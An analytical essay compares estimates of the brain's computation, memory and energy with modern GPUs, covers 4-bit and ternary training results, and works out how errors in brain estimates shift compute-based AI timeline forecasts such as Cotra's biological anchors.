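These models used 4-bit numbers for only part of their computation. Training failed when NVIDIA used them in every linear layer (a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix of weights), so it kept 16% of the 12-billion-parameter model's linear layers in BF16, along with several other parts of the network. The master weights were in FP32, and training required stochastic rounding of the gradients. NVIDIA tested the finished models in BF16, so the scores measure how well 4-bit training works, not how well the finished models run in 4 bits.

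The layers left in BF16 take up a large share of the time. If all linear layers are the same size and nothing else takes any time, training this way on Rubin would take

0.84/8.75 + 0.16 ≈ 0.26

of the time it takes in BF16. That is 3.9 times as fast, well short of the 8.75 in the specifications. NVIDIA's FP8 run left only about 5% of the network's blocks in BF16, which by the same method gives a factor of 3.8. Going from 8 bits to 4 would therefore save almost nothing. NVIDIA suggests that the sensitive layers could use an 8-bit format instead, which would raise the NVFP4 figure to about 7.5.

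Making up for the higher loss would also take more computation. When NVIDIA trained the 8-billion-parameter model in MXFP4, the 4-bit format with larger blocks, its loss was about 2.5% above the BF16 baseline, and it needed 36% more data to match NVFP4. If each percentage point took the same proportional increase in data, closing NVFP4's gap of 1.5% would take about 60% more data, though this is a rough extrapolation from one model. NVIDIA also found that switching to BF16 for the last part of training reduces the gap with less computation.

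Later recipes do somewhat better. In *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026), which covers models of up to 7 billion parameters, NVIDIA's recipe gave a loss 0.94% above BF16, and a modified recipe reduced this to 0.59%. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training* (October 2026) compares such recipes but leaves open whether its conclusions hold for larger production runs or for the training that follows pretraining. The evidence for using a GPU's FP8 rate is solid. Using its full NVFP4 rate assumes that nearly all of the network can run in 4 bits, which NVIDIA's own training runs did not achieve.

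### Weights with two or three values

Some networks use far fewer bits per weight. A ternary weight can only be −1, 0 or +1, which takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits. Applying it to an input means adding the input, subtracting it or skipping it, so this needs no multiplication, just as a synaptic event needs none.

The best-known ternary models are Microsoft's BitNet series. In *The Era of 1-bit LLMs* (2024), a BitNet model with 3 billion parameters had a perplexity of 9.91, slightly better than the 10.04 of an ordinary model of the same size. Its weights were ternary from the start of training, but its activations had 8 bits.

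In *Spectra*, Kaushal, Vaidhya and colleagues (2024) made a closer comparison by training ternary and 16-bit models in nine sizes, from 99 million to 3.9 billion parameters, all on the same 300 billion tokens. The largest ternary model matched the largest 16-bit model across the paper's benchmarks with 5.9 times fewer bits. The saving was less than tenfold because the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back stayed at 16 bits. Despite its equal benchmark scores, the ternary model was still worse at predicting ordinary web text.

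Kumar and colleagues' results suggest that ternary weights might do worse with more data, and this model had seen only about 77 tokens per parameter. Ma and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter BitNet model on 4 trillion tokens, or about 2,000 per parameter. It averaged 54.2 on a broad set of tests, compared with 55.2 for Qwen2.5, the best of five 16-bit models of similar size. The gap was larger on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where BitNet scored 53.2 and Qwen2.5 scored 60.3. BitNet's weights took up 0.4 gigabytes of memory, compared with 2.6 for Qwen2.5's. The two models differ in size, training data and method, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of using fewer bits.

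Ternary weights work this well only if the network is trained with them. Ma and colleagues also tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that other developers had converted to ternary weights after training it normally. It averaged 49.8 on a different set of tests, while the BitNet model, with a quarter of the parameters, averaged 60.7. The BitNet models still needed higher precision during training, when Ma and colleagues kept 16-bit master weights. Kaushal and colleagues also kept floating-point copies of their weights, so that small updates could accumulate until a ternary weight changed value.

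### Trading bits for parameters

A network with imprecise weights behaves much like a smaller network with exact ones. Kumar and colleagues therefore define an effective number of parameters, which for the weights alone is

N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))

where γ measures how sensitive the network is to rounding. The first few bits add the most, and beyond 8 or so there is little left to gain. Rounding the activations reduces the effective size further.

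Kumar and colleagues calculate that 7 to 8 bits give the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute, if weights and activations all have the same width and compute is proportional to parameters × training tokens × bits. They estimate that below 4 bits, a network would have to be more than four times as large to make up for the rounding. On Blackwell, NVFP4 is only four times as fast as FP16, so a 4-bit network that had to be four times as large, and so do four times as many multiplications, would run no faster than the original in FP16. On Rubin, it would still run 2.2 times as fast.

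Better methods have since lowered the optimal number of bits. *QuEST* (2025) reports stable training with weights and activations as narrow as one bit, and finds the best trade-off at about 4 bits, with 3 bits only slightly worse. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) argues that formulas fitted to integer formats, like Kumar's, fit floating-point formats poorly. It also concludes that the optimal precision rises with computing power, whereas Kumar and colleagues found that it depends on the compute budget only when model size is fixed.

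Maskey and colleagues get an even lower figure because they instead look for the precision that is best when the finished weights have to fit into a fixed amount of memory. They rounded only the weights and chose the allowed values to suit each group of weights instead of spacing them evenly. For this method γ is 3.32. The next table shows how many more parameters a model needs to match a 16-bit one, according to their formula. The number of bits includes each weight's share of its block's scale.

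| Bits per weight | Parameters needed | Memory saved at equal size | Memory saved at equal ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | – | – |
| 8.25 | 1.1 times | 1.9-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 4.25 | 1.4 times | 3.8-fold | 2.7-fold |
| 1.25 | 3.2 times | 12.8-fold | 4.0-fold |

Fewer bits always save memory in this table, but the saving at one bit is less than a third of what the bit width alone would give. The chip still multiplies in 16 bits, though, so a one-bit model with 3.2 times as many parameters does 3.2 times as many 16-bit multiplications.

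Maskey and colleagues tested the prediction on three models, each about 7.8 gigabytes, that were all trained on the same 150 billion tokens.

| | 4 billion parameters, 16 bits | 12 billion, 4 bits | 31 billion, 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 33.2 | 50.9 | 51.6 |
| School-level maths (GSM8K) | 27.9 | 48.5 | 45.3 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 12.8 | 15.2 | 18.3 |
| Tokens per second, one user | 89 | 79 | 61 |
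| Multiplications per token, relative to the first model | 1 | 3 | 8 |

Both low-bit models beat the 16-bit one, though most of the improvement came from going to 4 bits. The low-bit models were only slightly slower for a single user, when memory bandwidth limits speed. Maskey and colleagues measured no speed-up from low-bit weights once the chip was processing 256 inputs together. The 31-billion-parameter model also took about eight times as much computation to train as the 16-bit one, so the models are fairly matched on memory but not on compute.

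### Learning and acting with the same synapses

If synapses followed Maskey and colleagues' formula, a synapse with 4.25 bits would be worth 73% of a 16-bit weight, and one with 1.25 bits would be worth 32%. Researchers disagree about whether synapses store one bit or four, and the difference would then change the brain's effective size by a factor of about 2.3. Even the difference between one bit and sixteen would change it by only half an order of magnitude, and a brain could make up for this by having more synapses. The formula comes from language models with at most 3.9 billion parameters, so applying it to 10¹⁴ synapses is speculative, but it suggests that a few bits per synapse needn't be a serious handicap.

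Kumar and colleagues' finding about training data also suggests that the brain's synapses should be fairly tolerant of rounding, if networks become sensitive to it because each weight has to hold a lot of information. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses has about 100,000 synapses per second of experience. A second of sight and sound surely contains more information than a single token, but it would have to contain as much as 100,000 tokens for the brain to reach even one token per synapse, compared with Llama 3's 2,000 per parameter.

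The evidence that a few bits are enough is weaker for activations, the signals that pass between neurons, than for weights. Kumar and colleagues found that training often broke down when activations had 3 bits or fewer, but not when weights had 3 bits, and the BitNet models keep activations at 8 bits. The nearest biological equivalent of an activation is a firing rate, so one low-precision activation may correspond to many synaptic events.

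A network can also learn to compensate for a rounded weight, because the rounding error is always the same, but it can't compensate this way for a synapse's noise. Malkin and colleagues' networks did learn with randomly varying weights, but only to recognise handwritten digits.

Artificial networks and brains differ most in how they learn. An artificial network can calculate with 4-bit weights during training because the program keeps a separate 16-bit or 32-bit copy, which developers can discard when training ends. The brain keeps learning with the same synapses it uses to compute, and no one has found a separate, more precise set. Cannell used this difference to defend his assumption of 8-bit synapses. He thought 4 bits might be enough to run a network, but that long-term storage needs about 8 because it has to accumulate many noisy measurements.

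He is right that the small changes have to accumulate somewhere, but they don't have to accumulate in the synapse's strength. In a ternary network, the weight used to compute the output has three possible values, while the master copy that accumulates the small changes has thousands. A synapse's master copy could be the chemical tally that Bartol and colleagues suggest.

Instead of keeping a tally, a synapse could change strength in occasional random jumps, which resemble stochastic rounding. NVIDIA's results don't show that such jumps would be enough for the brain, because NVIDIA used stochastic rounding only for the gradients and then added the results to FP32 master weights. So far, 4-bit training has used 4-bit numbers for multiplication but stored the weights much more precisely.

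On a GPU, that storage takes far more memory than the working weights. For each weight, NVIDIA kept a master copy, a gradient and the two running averages used by the training algorithm, Adam, all in FP32. Those four 32-bit numbers take 128 bits. A finished NVFP4 network needs 4.5 bits per weight, so a machine that has to keep learning would need about 28 times as much memory.

The extra arithmetic is negligible in ordinary training, because NVIDIA updated the weights only once every 6 million tokens. Some synapses seem to change after far less experience. A GPU that imitated them by updating its weights after every event would have to read and write the 32-bit numbers each time, so its speed would depend mainly on memory bandwidth, however fast it could multiply 4-bit numbers.

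## Setting the brain beside a GPU

The main estimates of the brain's computing power run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The table shows Rubin's dense rates divided by four values in this range, so a figure of 40 means one Rubin performs 40 times as many operations per second as estimated for the brain. Figures in bold are between 0.1 and 10, which puts Rubin within a factor of ten of the brain estimate.

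| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | FP32 | FP16 | FP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 13 | 400 | 1,750 | 3,500 |
| 10¹⁴ | **1.3** | 40 | 175 | 350 |
| 10¹⁵ | **0.13** | **4** | 17.5 | 35 |
| 10¹⁷ | 0.0013 | 0.04 | **0.18** | **0.35** |

The GPU's speed is within a factor of ten of the brain's in only five of the 16 figures. The GPU is more than ten times faster in nine and more than ten times slower in two.

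All the measurements suggest that eight bits are enough to store a synapse's strength, so FP8 is the fairest format for estimates that count synaptic events. In FP8, Rubin is 17.5 to 1,750 times faster than the brain on estimates of 10¹⁵ or less, so the claim that a GPU comes within a factor of ten of the brain is now out of date on those estimates. It was accurate at the 10¹⁵ estimate for the H100, which performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ FP8 operations per second.

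The two bold figures for 10¹⁷ are less certain. An estimate of 10¹⁷ can come from assuming 100 operations per synaptic event, which might need only 8 bits, or from Hodgkin–Huxley neuron models, which need more. At 16 bits, Rubin falls short of 10¹⁷ by a factor of 25.

All of the chip's figures are peaks. If Rubin achieved 40% of its FP8 peak, as Meta's H100s did in BF16, the ratio at 10¹⁵ would fall from 17.5 to 7, which is within a factor of ten. The ratio at 10¹⁷ would fall to 0.07, which is outside that range.

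The choice of brain estimate affects the answer most, changing it by a factor of 10,000 from the top of the table to the bottom. The number format changes it by a factor of up to 269, but going from 8 to 4 bits changes it only by a factor of two.

### A gaming card at 32 and 8 bits

Byrnes made his comparison in January 2023 with an RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* puts the card at 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, close to his upper bound of 10¹⁴ for the brain. This is the card's 32-bit rate. It has 16,384 general-purpose units, each of which can do one 32-bit multiply-accumulate per clock cycle, at up to 2.52 billion cycles per second:

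16,384 × 2 × 2.52 × 10⁹ ≈ 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s

The card's Tensor Cores can do about 6.6 × 10¹⁴ 8-bit operations per second, eight times as many. That is 6.6 times Byrnes's upper bound for the brain and two-thirds of 10¹⁵, the middle of Carlsmith's range. Byrnes's conclusion that the card has enough arithmetic would therefore hold even if the bound were six times too low.

He gave a 75% probability that one such PC could run a human-level AGI at human speed, after a few years of work on software efficiency. He also expected that a program written to suit the chip might need 100 times less computation than one that imitates neurons, but he did not justify that number.

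### Memory for 10¹⁴ synapses

GPUs do much worse on memory. At 4.7 bits each, 10¹⁴ synapses need 59 terabytes and 10¹⁵ need 590. A Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes, according to NVIDIA, so storing the weights would take about 200 to 2,000 of them. Even at one bit per synapse, it would take about 43 to 430.

A program also has to store which neurons each synapse connects. An ordinary matrix of weights records this by each weight's position, but a matrix covering every possible pair of 86 billion neurons would have 7 × 10²¹ entries, nearly all of them zero. The program would instead need a list of targets for each neuron. Identifying one neuron in 86 billion takes 37 bits, which brings the total to about 42 bits per synapse. For 10¹⁴ synapses, that is 525 terabytes, or the memory of about 1,800 Rubins.

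The precision of the weights hardly affects the size of such a list. Going from 8-bit to 4-bit weights would reduce each entry from 45 bits to 41. Shorter addresses would save more. Many connections are between nearby neurons, and picking out one neuron among a million neighbours takes only 20 bits.

Some simulations avoid storing the connections. NVIDIA's *Researchers Demo ‘Almost-Unlimited Size’ Brain Simulations Using GPUs* describes a University of Sussex simulation of a macaque's visual cortex, with 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synaptic weights, on one desktop GPU. Whenever a neuron fired, the program regenerated its connections and weights. The simulation took 35% less time than an earlier run on a supercomputer. But this works only if a rule can generate the weights. A brain's weights depend on what it has learned, so a program has to store them.

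### Why 1,000 GPUs would run 1,000 copies

A synapse stores a weight and applies it in the same place, while a GPU has to fetch its weights from memory. A Rubin GPU reads its memory at 19.2 terabytes per second, so reading all of it takes 15 milliseconds. If 350 Rubins together hold a network of 10¹⁴ 8-bit weights, and every weight takes part in every update, the network can update at most 67 times a second, however fast the chips multiply.

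In those 15 milliseconds, each chip has time to use every weight about 450 times, but one copy of the network uses each weight only once per update. That copy can't use the spare arithmetic capacity to work ahead, because the inputs to each update depend on the result of the previous one. Other copies of the network can use that capacity by applying the same weights to different inputs.

The same limit applies to the 1,000 GPUs that Cannell proposed in *Brain Efficiency*. Each can do enough arithmetic to run one copy at the brain's speed, so together they could run about 1,000 copies, but they couldn't run one copy 1,000 times faster.

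| | 2021 GPUs, Cannell's estimate | Rubin, 8-bit weights | Rubin, NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs needed to hold 10¹⁴ weights | About 1,000 | 350 | 195 |
| Copies they can run at once | About 1,000 | 450 | 510 |
| Updates per second | About the brain's speed | 67 | 67 |

Dividing the chips' total arithmetic by the brain's, as Cannell does, would give a higher number for Rubin. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, 350 Rubins have enough FP8 arithmetic for about 6,000 copies. But 10¹⁵ FLOP/s covers only the synapses that receive a spike, and these would differ between copies. For the copies to share each memory fetch, the chips have to process every synapse at every update, which takes 1.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s per copy.

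One copy could run faster if its weights were spread over more chips. With 3,500 Rubins, each chip would hold a tenth as many weights and could read them ten times as often, if the connections between the chips were fast enough. Most of the chips' arithmetic capacity would still be unused.

The copies also have to keep identical weights. If each one learned from its own experience, their weights would soon differ, and each would need its own 350 GPUs. So the 450 copies are more like one person answering 450 questions at once, without remembering any of them, than 450 separate people.

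### Multiplying by zero

Cannell raised another problem in the comments under Byrnes's post. A GPU reaches its advertised speed only on dense matrix multiplication, in which every input connects to every output. Cannell estimated that at most a tenth of the possible connections within a patch of cortex exist, so a dense matrix would need at least 10¹⁵ entries to hold 10¹⁴ synapses. Updating every entry 100 times a second would take at least 10¹⁷ operations per second.

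At one spike per second, only 10¹⁴ of these operations would correspond to a spike arriving at a real synapse. The other 99.9% would multiply by zero. Rubin's FP8 rate is 18% of what the dense calculation needs, or 9% if each multiply-accumulate counts as two operations. A Rubin with enough memory would therefore come roughly within a factor of ten of the required rate, even with all the multiplications by zero, but the RTX 4090 would fall short by a factor of at least 150.

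A program can skip the zeros by looking up a neuron's synapses only when the neuron fires. Memory bandwidth then limits its speed. Cannell allowed one byte per synaptic event, so 10¹⁴ events per second would take the bandwidth of 100 RTX 4090s or about five Rubins. If the program also has to fetch the address of each target, at 42 bits per synapse, it would need 27 Rubins. One Rubin could then handle 3.7 × 10¹² events per second, about 1/4,800 of its FP8 rate. That would be 0.04 times the rate of a brain at 10¹⁴ events per second, compared with 175 times at the FP8 rate.

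Even this assumes that memory always delivers data at full speed, which is unlikely when spikes go to scattered targets. Supercomputers are much slower on similar work. TOP500's *HPCG* (2025) ranks them on a problem whose matrix is mostly zeros. The leader, El Capitan, achieves 1.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s on it, about 1% of the 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s it achieves on the standard dense test.

Researchers who simulate spiking networks have the same difficulty. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) identifies frequent, irregular memory access as a major bottleneck in these simulations, which need little arithmetic. Its test network has only about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses, but SpiNNaker, a computer built for neural simulation, initially ran it 20 times slower than real time with time steps of 0.1 milliseconds. Chips that place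 memory beside the processing circuits can reduce the bottleneck, and in this respect they are more like synapses than a GPU is.

### Does a capable system need the brain's memory?

Byrnes doubts that a capable system needs anything like 59 terabytes. He originally guessed that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of information, or 0.001 bits per synapse. He started from GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. He guessed that engineers could compress it to 100 gigabytes, and that it would still hold 100 times as much as any person knows about grammar, vocabulary, celebrity gossip and the like. A person's knowledge of these things would then take up about one gigabyte. He thinks that at least a tenth of the cortex mainly stores such knowledge, so the whole cortex would store at most about 10 gigabytes. Storing 100 bits every second for 25 years gives the same total.

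If he is right, the brain has thousands of times more capacity in its synapses than it has information to store. Byrnes attributes part of this gap to repetition. Each small region of the visual cortex has to learn to detect edges in its own part of the visual field, while a convolutional network uses one set of weights everywhere. Synapses also do calculations, so a fact used in 1,000 calculations might need 1,000 synapses.

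In June 2024 Byrnes raised his limit to 100 gigabytes, after a commenter reminded him of Kim Peek, who had supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. He thinks the change makes little difference to his conclusion, but 100 gigabytes wouldn't fit in the RTX 4090's 24 gigabytes of memory, and the card's bandwidth would let it read that much only ten times a second. Byrnes argues that most memories are dormant until something prompts them, so a program wouldn't have to read everything each time. One Rubin could hold the full 100 gigabytes and read it 192 times a second.

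Cannell objected that the amount of information in a network has little to do with how large an efficient network must be. A small neural network can store a three-dimensional scene, but reconstructing a single point requires using every parameter. A tree or lookup table takes up much more space but needs only a few steps per point. If the brain's network resembles the lookup table, compressing it would save memory but require more arithmetic.

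Byrnes replied that the brain should then accomplish more per operation than GPT-3, but he estimated that it accomplishes less. He compared 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP for a forward and backward pass through GPT-3 with 3 × 10¹² for a tenth of the cortex over 0.3 seconds, his guess at the length of a thought. By these figures, GPT-3 is ten times as efficient. But a forward pass takes about two FLOPs per parameter and a backward pass about four, so the total is about 10¹² and GPT-3 is only about three times as efficient. Cannell used 8 × 10¹¹ and considered the two roughly equal, given the uncertainty. Nobody knows whether a pass through GPT-3 accomplishes as much as 0.3 seconds of human thought, so the comparison is weak evidence for either side.

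Another commenter thought Byrnes had assumed his conclusion, because his estimate takes for granted that a 2022 language model already stores everything necessary for human-level language. Whether it does is the hardest part of the question. The commenter also suspected that spare capacity helps a network learn, even if the finished knowledge would fit in less space. Byrnes has since accepted that spare capacity matters for learning. He suggests that the brain may use most of its capacity to track a vast number of unlikely hypotheses, in case evidence for one of them accumulates. But he guesses that this is relevant to less than 1% of synaptic events, so a program could mostly run on a much smaller compressed model.

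A computer engineer in the same discussion calculated that a brain's weights would take 68 terabytes at one byte each. He also argued that a GPU needs a separate copy of its program for each part of an image it processes in parallel. This is wrong for a GPU's main memory, because the chip can fetch one set of weights and apply it to every part of the image. Sharing weights works only if all the parts can use the same ones, which is probably true of edge detection but may not be true of most of the cortex.

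Today's language models give Byrnes some support. Kimi K2.5, one of the models NVIDIA uses to compare its systems, has a trillion parameters. At 4.5 bits each, its weights would take about 560 gigabytes and fit on two Rubins, while storing the strengths of 10¹⁴ synapses would take about 200 Rubins. Useful systems can therefore use far less memory than the brain, though some human abilities, such as continual learning, may need much more.

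### Comparing communication

Measuring communication avoids having to decide how many operations to count for each synaptic event. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* compares the brain with computers directly in traversed edges per second (TEPS), the measure behind its FLOP/s estimate. In the TEPS benchmark, a computer searches a large random network, following the links from one point to its neighbours and then to their neighbours. The record in 2014 was 23 trillion TEPS, near the bottom of the brain's range of 18 trillion to 640 trillion.

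NVIDIA has since reported a score of 410 trillion links per second with 8,192 H100s, or about 50 billion per GPU. If a brain handles 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second, this system matches the communication of about four brains, so matching one would take roughly 2,000 H100s. At one operation per event, the system's peak FP8 arithmetic matches that of about 160,000 brains.

The benchmark is an imperfect stand-in for a brain. NVIDIA's network had 35 trillion links, about a third of 10¹⁴ synapses, and 2.2 trillion points, about 25 times the number of neurons in a brain. AI Impacts expects the number of links to matter more than the number of points, and thinks a brain with many local connections would be somewhat easier to process than a random network. AI Impacts also assumes that following a link does the same job as a spike, and leaves out communication within neurons. These simplifications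 could change the result considerably, but the result would have to be off by a factor of about 2,000 for one H100 to be enough.

### Power

The brain uses about 20 watts. NVIDIA's specifications for a 100-megawatt data centre allow for 40,000 Rubin GPUs, or 2,500 watts for each GPU and its share of the other equipment. That is about 125 times the brain's power. In 2021, Cannell found a gap of about 30 times by comparing 10 watts for the brain with 300 for a GPU.

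The gap is much smaller for arithmetic per joule. On the data-centre figure, Rubin can perform 7 × 10¹² FP8 operations per joule at peak speed. A 20-watt brain performs 5 × 10¹² operations per joule if it runs at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and 5 × 10¹³ if it runs at 10¹⁵. Rubin is therefore about 1.4 times as efficient as the brain on the lower estimate and about a seventh as efficient on the higher one.

Moving the weights takes much of the extra energy. Cannell calculated that reading 10¹⁵ bits from memory chips about 3 centimetres away would take almost 3,000 joules per update, or 300 kilowatts at 100 updates a second. In the brain, the weights stay in place and only the neurons' outputs travel that far. There are about 10,000 times fewer outputs than weights.

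The 350 Rubin GPUs that hold one 8-bit network would use about 870 kilowatts, the same as about 43,000 brains. If 450 copies of the network shared the weights, each copy would use 1.9 kilowatts, or about 95 times as much as a brain.

Byrnes doesn't think energy efficiency matters much in practice. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a machine that used 1,000 times as much power as the brain would cost only about $2 an hour in electricity, far less than his local minimum wage. At the same rate, electricity would cost about 19 cents an hour for each of the 450 copies sharing 350 Rubins, but about $87 for a single copy using all 350. His argument therefore holds only if many copies share weights or the system has much less memory than the brain.

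### What one GPU can match

One GPU clearly meets only the weakest of the four meanings of "match", which is equal raw arithmetic. In FP8, Rubin exceeds every brain estimate up to 10¹⁵ and is within a factor of ten of estimates up to about 1.7 × 10¹⁷. But it would fall short by a factor of more than 100,000 if every neuron needed its own deep network.

One GPU can't run a brain-sized network at the brain's speed because it can't hold the weights, but large groups of GPUs can hold them. *CerebroSim* (2026) cites a model with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses that ran on 14,012 GPUs, or about 3.4 billion synapses per GPU. According to Futurism's *Computer Brain*, a team at the Jülich research centre in Germany has scaled up a spiking network on the JUPITER supercomputer to 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, about the size of the human cerebral cortex.

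A network the size of the brain doesn't necessarily reproduce its mechanisms. Nobody has measured all the connections in a human brain or their strengths, so the builders of these networks have to fill them in by other means. More detailed simulations are still much smaller. *CerebroSim* also describes a model of a mouse's whole cortex, with 9 million detailed neurons and 26 billion synapses. The simulation used 145,728 nodes of the Fugaku supercomputer and ran at an estimated 7.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. That is less than half of one Rubin's FP8 peak, although the two figures are for different precisions.

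We don't yet know whether one GPU can perform the brain's tasks. If Byrnes is right that 100 gigabytes are enough, a single Rubin has the necessary memory, bandwidth and arithmetic capacity, and only the software is missing. But if a system with human abilities needs as many weights as the brain has synapses, it will take about 200 Rubins just to store those weights at 4.7 bits each.

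## Whether an error of ten or a hundred times matters for forecasts

Some forecasters expect advanced AI to arrive once developers have a certain amount of computing power. If they get that amount wrong, the date moves, and how far it moves depends on how fast computing power grows. Suppose developers have an amount C today and it grows by a factor of g each year. After t years they have C × gᵗ, which reaches the required amount R when

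t = log(R/C) / log g

If the true requirement is k times R, the time becomes log(kR/C) / log g. Subtracting the first time from the second leaves

delay = log k / log g

C and R cancel out, so if growth is steady, a tenfold underestimate causes the same delay whether the requirement is close or far off. A tenfold overestimate moves the date earlier by the same amount.

When computing power doubles every two years, g is √2, and a factor of ten takes 6.6 years. Training compute for leading language models has grown much faster, because developers have spent more money each year and run their chips for longer, as well as buying better ones. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6. At that rate, the delay for a tenfold error is 1.4 years, or 1.3 to 1.7 years across the interval.

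Better algorithms and data also reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates of this reduction, which range from a factor of about 3 to 4 a year. Multiplying the fivefold yearly growth in compute by 3 gives growth of 15 times a year in *effective compute*, so a tenfold error means a delay of about 0.9 years. The low and high ends of both ranges give delays of 11 and 9 months.

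MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher estimate of 16 to 60 times a year, which would cut the delay to five or six months. But that estimate measures how quickly developers reduce the compute needed to match an ability that some model already has. Catching up may be easier than building the first model with that ability, so this rate is less suitable for forecasting when a new ability will appear.

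| Size of error | Doubling every 2 years | 5 times a year | 15 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times (8 bits per operation instead of 4) | 2 years | 5 months | 3 months |
| 10 times | 6.6 years | 1.4 years | 0.9 years |
| 100 times | 13.3 years | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 10,000 times (Carlsmith's whole range) | 26.6 years | 5.7 years | 3.4 years |

On current trends, the choice between 4-bit and 8-bit synapses therefore shifts forecasts by less than half a year. People made similar arguments when computing power was growing more slowly. In Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary debate with several forecasters, Hans Moravec says that even two tenfold errors in the same direction would shift his date by only about 7 years. That is correct if computing power doubles about once a year.

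### How Cotra used the brain estimate

Moravec compared a computer's speed with a brain's, which leaves out the computation needed for training. Carlsmith gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, which played about 5 million games of Go during training. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, therefore asked when developers could afford to train a "transformative" model, one that, if people ran many copies of it, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

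She considered six biological anchors. The table gives her median for each, as summarised by Epoch AI, and the effect of a brain estimate ten times as high.

| Anchor | What sets the training compute | Median (FLOP) | Effect of a tenfold higher brain estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The brain's operations from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 10 times |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network on the scale of the brain, with 1 to 1,000 seconds of experience per training example | 10³² | About 63 times |
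| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with 1,000 to 1 million seconds | 3 × 10³⁴ | About 63 times |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with 1 million to 1 billion seconds | 10³⁷ | About 63 times |
| Genome | The same computation per second, but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10 times |
| Evolution | All the computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | None directly |

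The *horizon* is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. It is very short for a model that predicts the next word, but a model that has to learn a new skill over several months may need months of experience for each training example.

The brain estimate enters the neural network anchors twice. A network that performs more operations per second also has more parameters, and a network with more parameters needs more training examples. Cotra assumed that the number of examples grows roughly as the number of parameters to the power of 0.8. If F is the model's FLOP per second of experience, then

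training compute ∝ F × F^0.8 = F^1.8

A tenfold error in F therefore changes the total by a factor of 10^1.8, or about 63, and the delay is 1.8 times as long as the simple formula gives.

The evolution anchor hardly depends on estimates of the human brain's computation. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor had the nervous system of a small worm and performed about 10,000 FLOP/s. But if researchers have miscounted the operations in each synaptic event, the worm's figure needs the same correction.

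Cotra gave the three neural network anchors a combined 65% of the weight, the genome and evolution anchors 10% each, and the lifetime anchor 5%. The remaining 10% covered the possibility that every anchor was too low. So 80% of the weight was on anchors that use the human brain estimate, and an error in that estimate would have moved them all in the same direction.

Cotra then estimated when developers could afford these totals. From 2025 on, she assumed that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years, that better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years, and that spending would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest country's GDP. Together, these trends multiply effective compute by about 2.5 each year. At that rate, a tenfold error in the brain estimate moves the neural network anchors by 4.6 years, and a hundredfold error moves them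 by 9.2. Once spending reaches its limit, each tenfold error moves them by 7.5 years. The brain estimate therefore mattered quite a lot in the 2020 model, which had a median date of 2052 that she rounded to 2050.

### Training runs that have passed a human lifetime

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to compare with real models. A person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to reach their most productive age. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the brain performs

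10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP

in that time. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the total is 10²⁶.

Developers have passed both totals. Google used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train PaLM, a language model it released in 2022, according to Epoch AI. The largest training run Epoch AI lists is that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. It used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 200 times as much as PaLM a little over three years earlier. A hundredfold error in the brain estimate would thus have changed the date when training runs overtook a human lifetime by about three years, but it no longer affects whether they have done so.

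Neither model has had an effect like the Industrial Revolution, so doing as many operations as a brain does in 32 years isn't enough by itself. Cotra expected this, and raised the median for the lifetime anchor by a factor of about 1,000, to 10²⁷ FLOP, partly because artificial networks learn from far more data than people do. GPT-3 trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of reading, and AlphaStar, which plays the game StarCraft II, trained on 10,000 lifetimes of experience. Babies may also be born with useful assumptions about faces, objects and language, which a network has to learn.

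Cotra also reasoned that if a transformative model needed only slightly more compute than existing ones, some company would probably have trained it already. So she ruled out totals below AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP and gave less weight to those between 10²³ and 10²⁷. This raised the lifetime anchor's median to the 10²⁸ FLOP in the table.

Cotra's totals assumed the algorithms of 2020. If algorithms improved threefold a year, each operation in 2025 achieved as much as 243 did in 2020, and Grok 4's training run was equivalent to about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That exceeds her total of 10²⁷ and the 10²⁹ that the same adjustment gives for a brain that runs at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The lifetime anchor therefore looks less plausible at either speed, but it isn't refuted, because these totals are medians and the anchor gives a 50% chance that the requirement is higher.

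A much higher estimate of the brain's computation would put even the unadjusted total out of reach for now. If every neuron needed its own deep network, the whole brain would take about 10²¹ FLOP/s, and a lifetime would total 10³⁰ FLOP. That is 2,000 times Grok 4's total, and training compute growing 5 times a year would take almost five years to increase that much.

### Larger uncertainties in the same forecast

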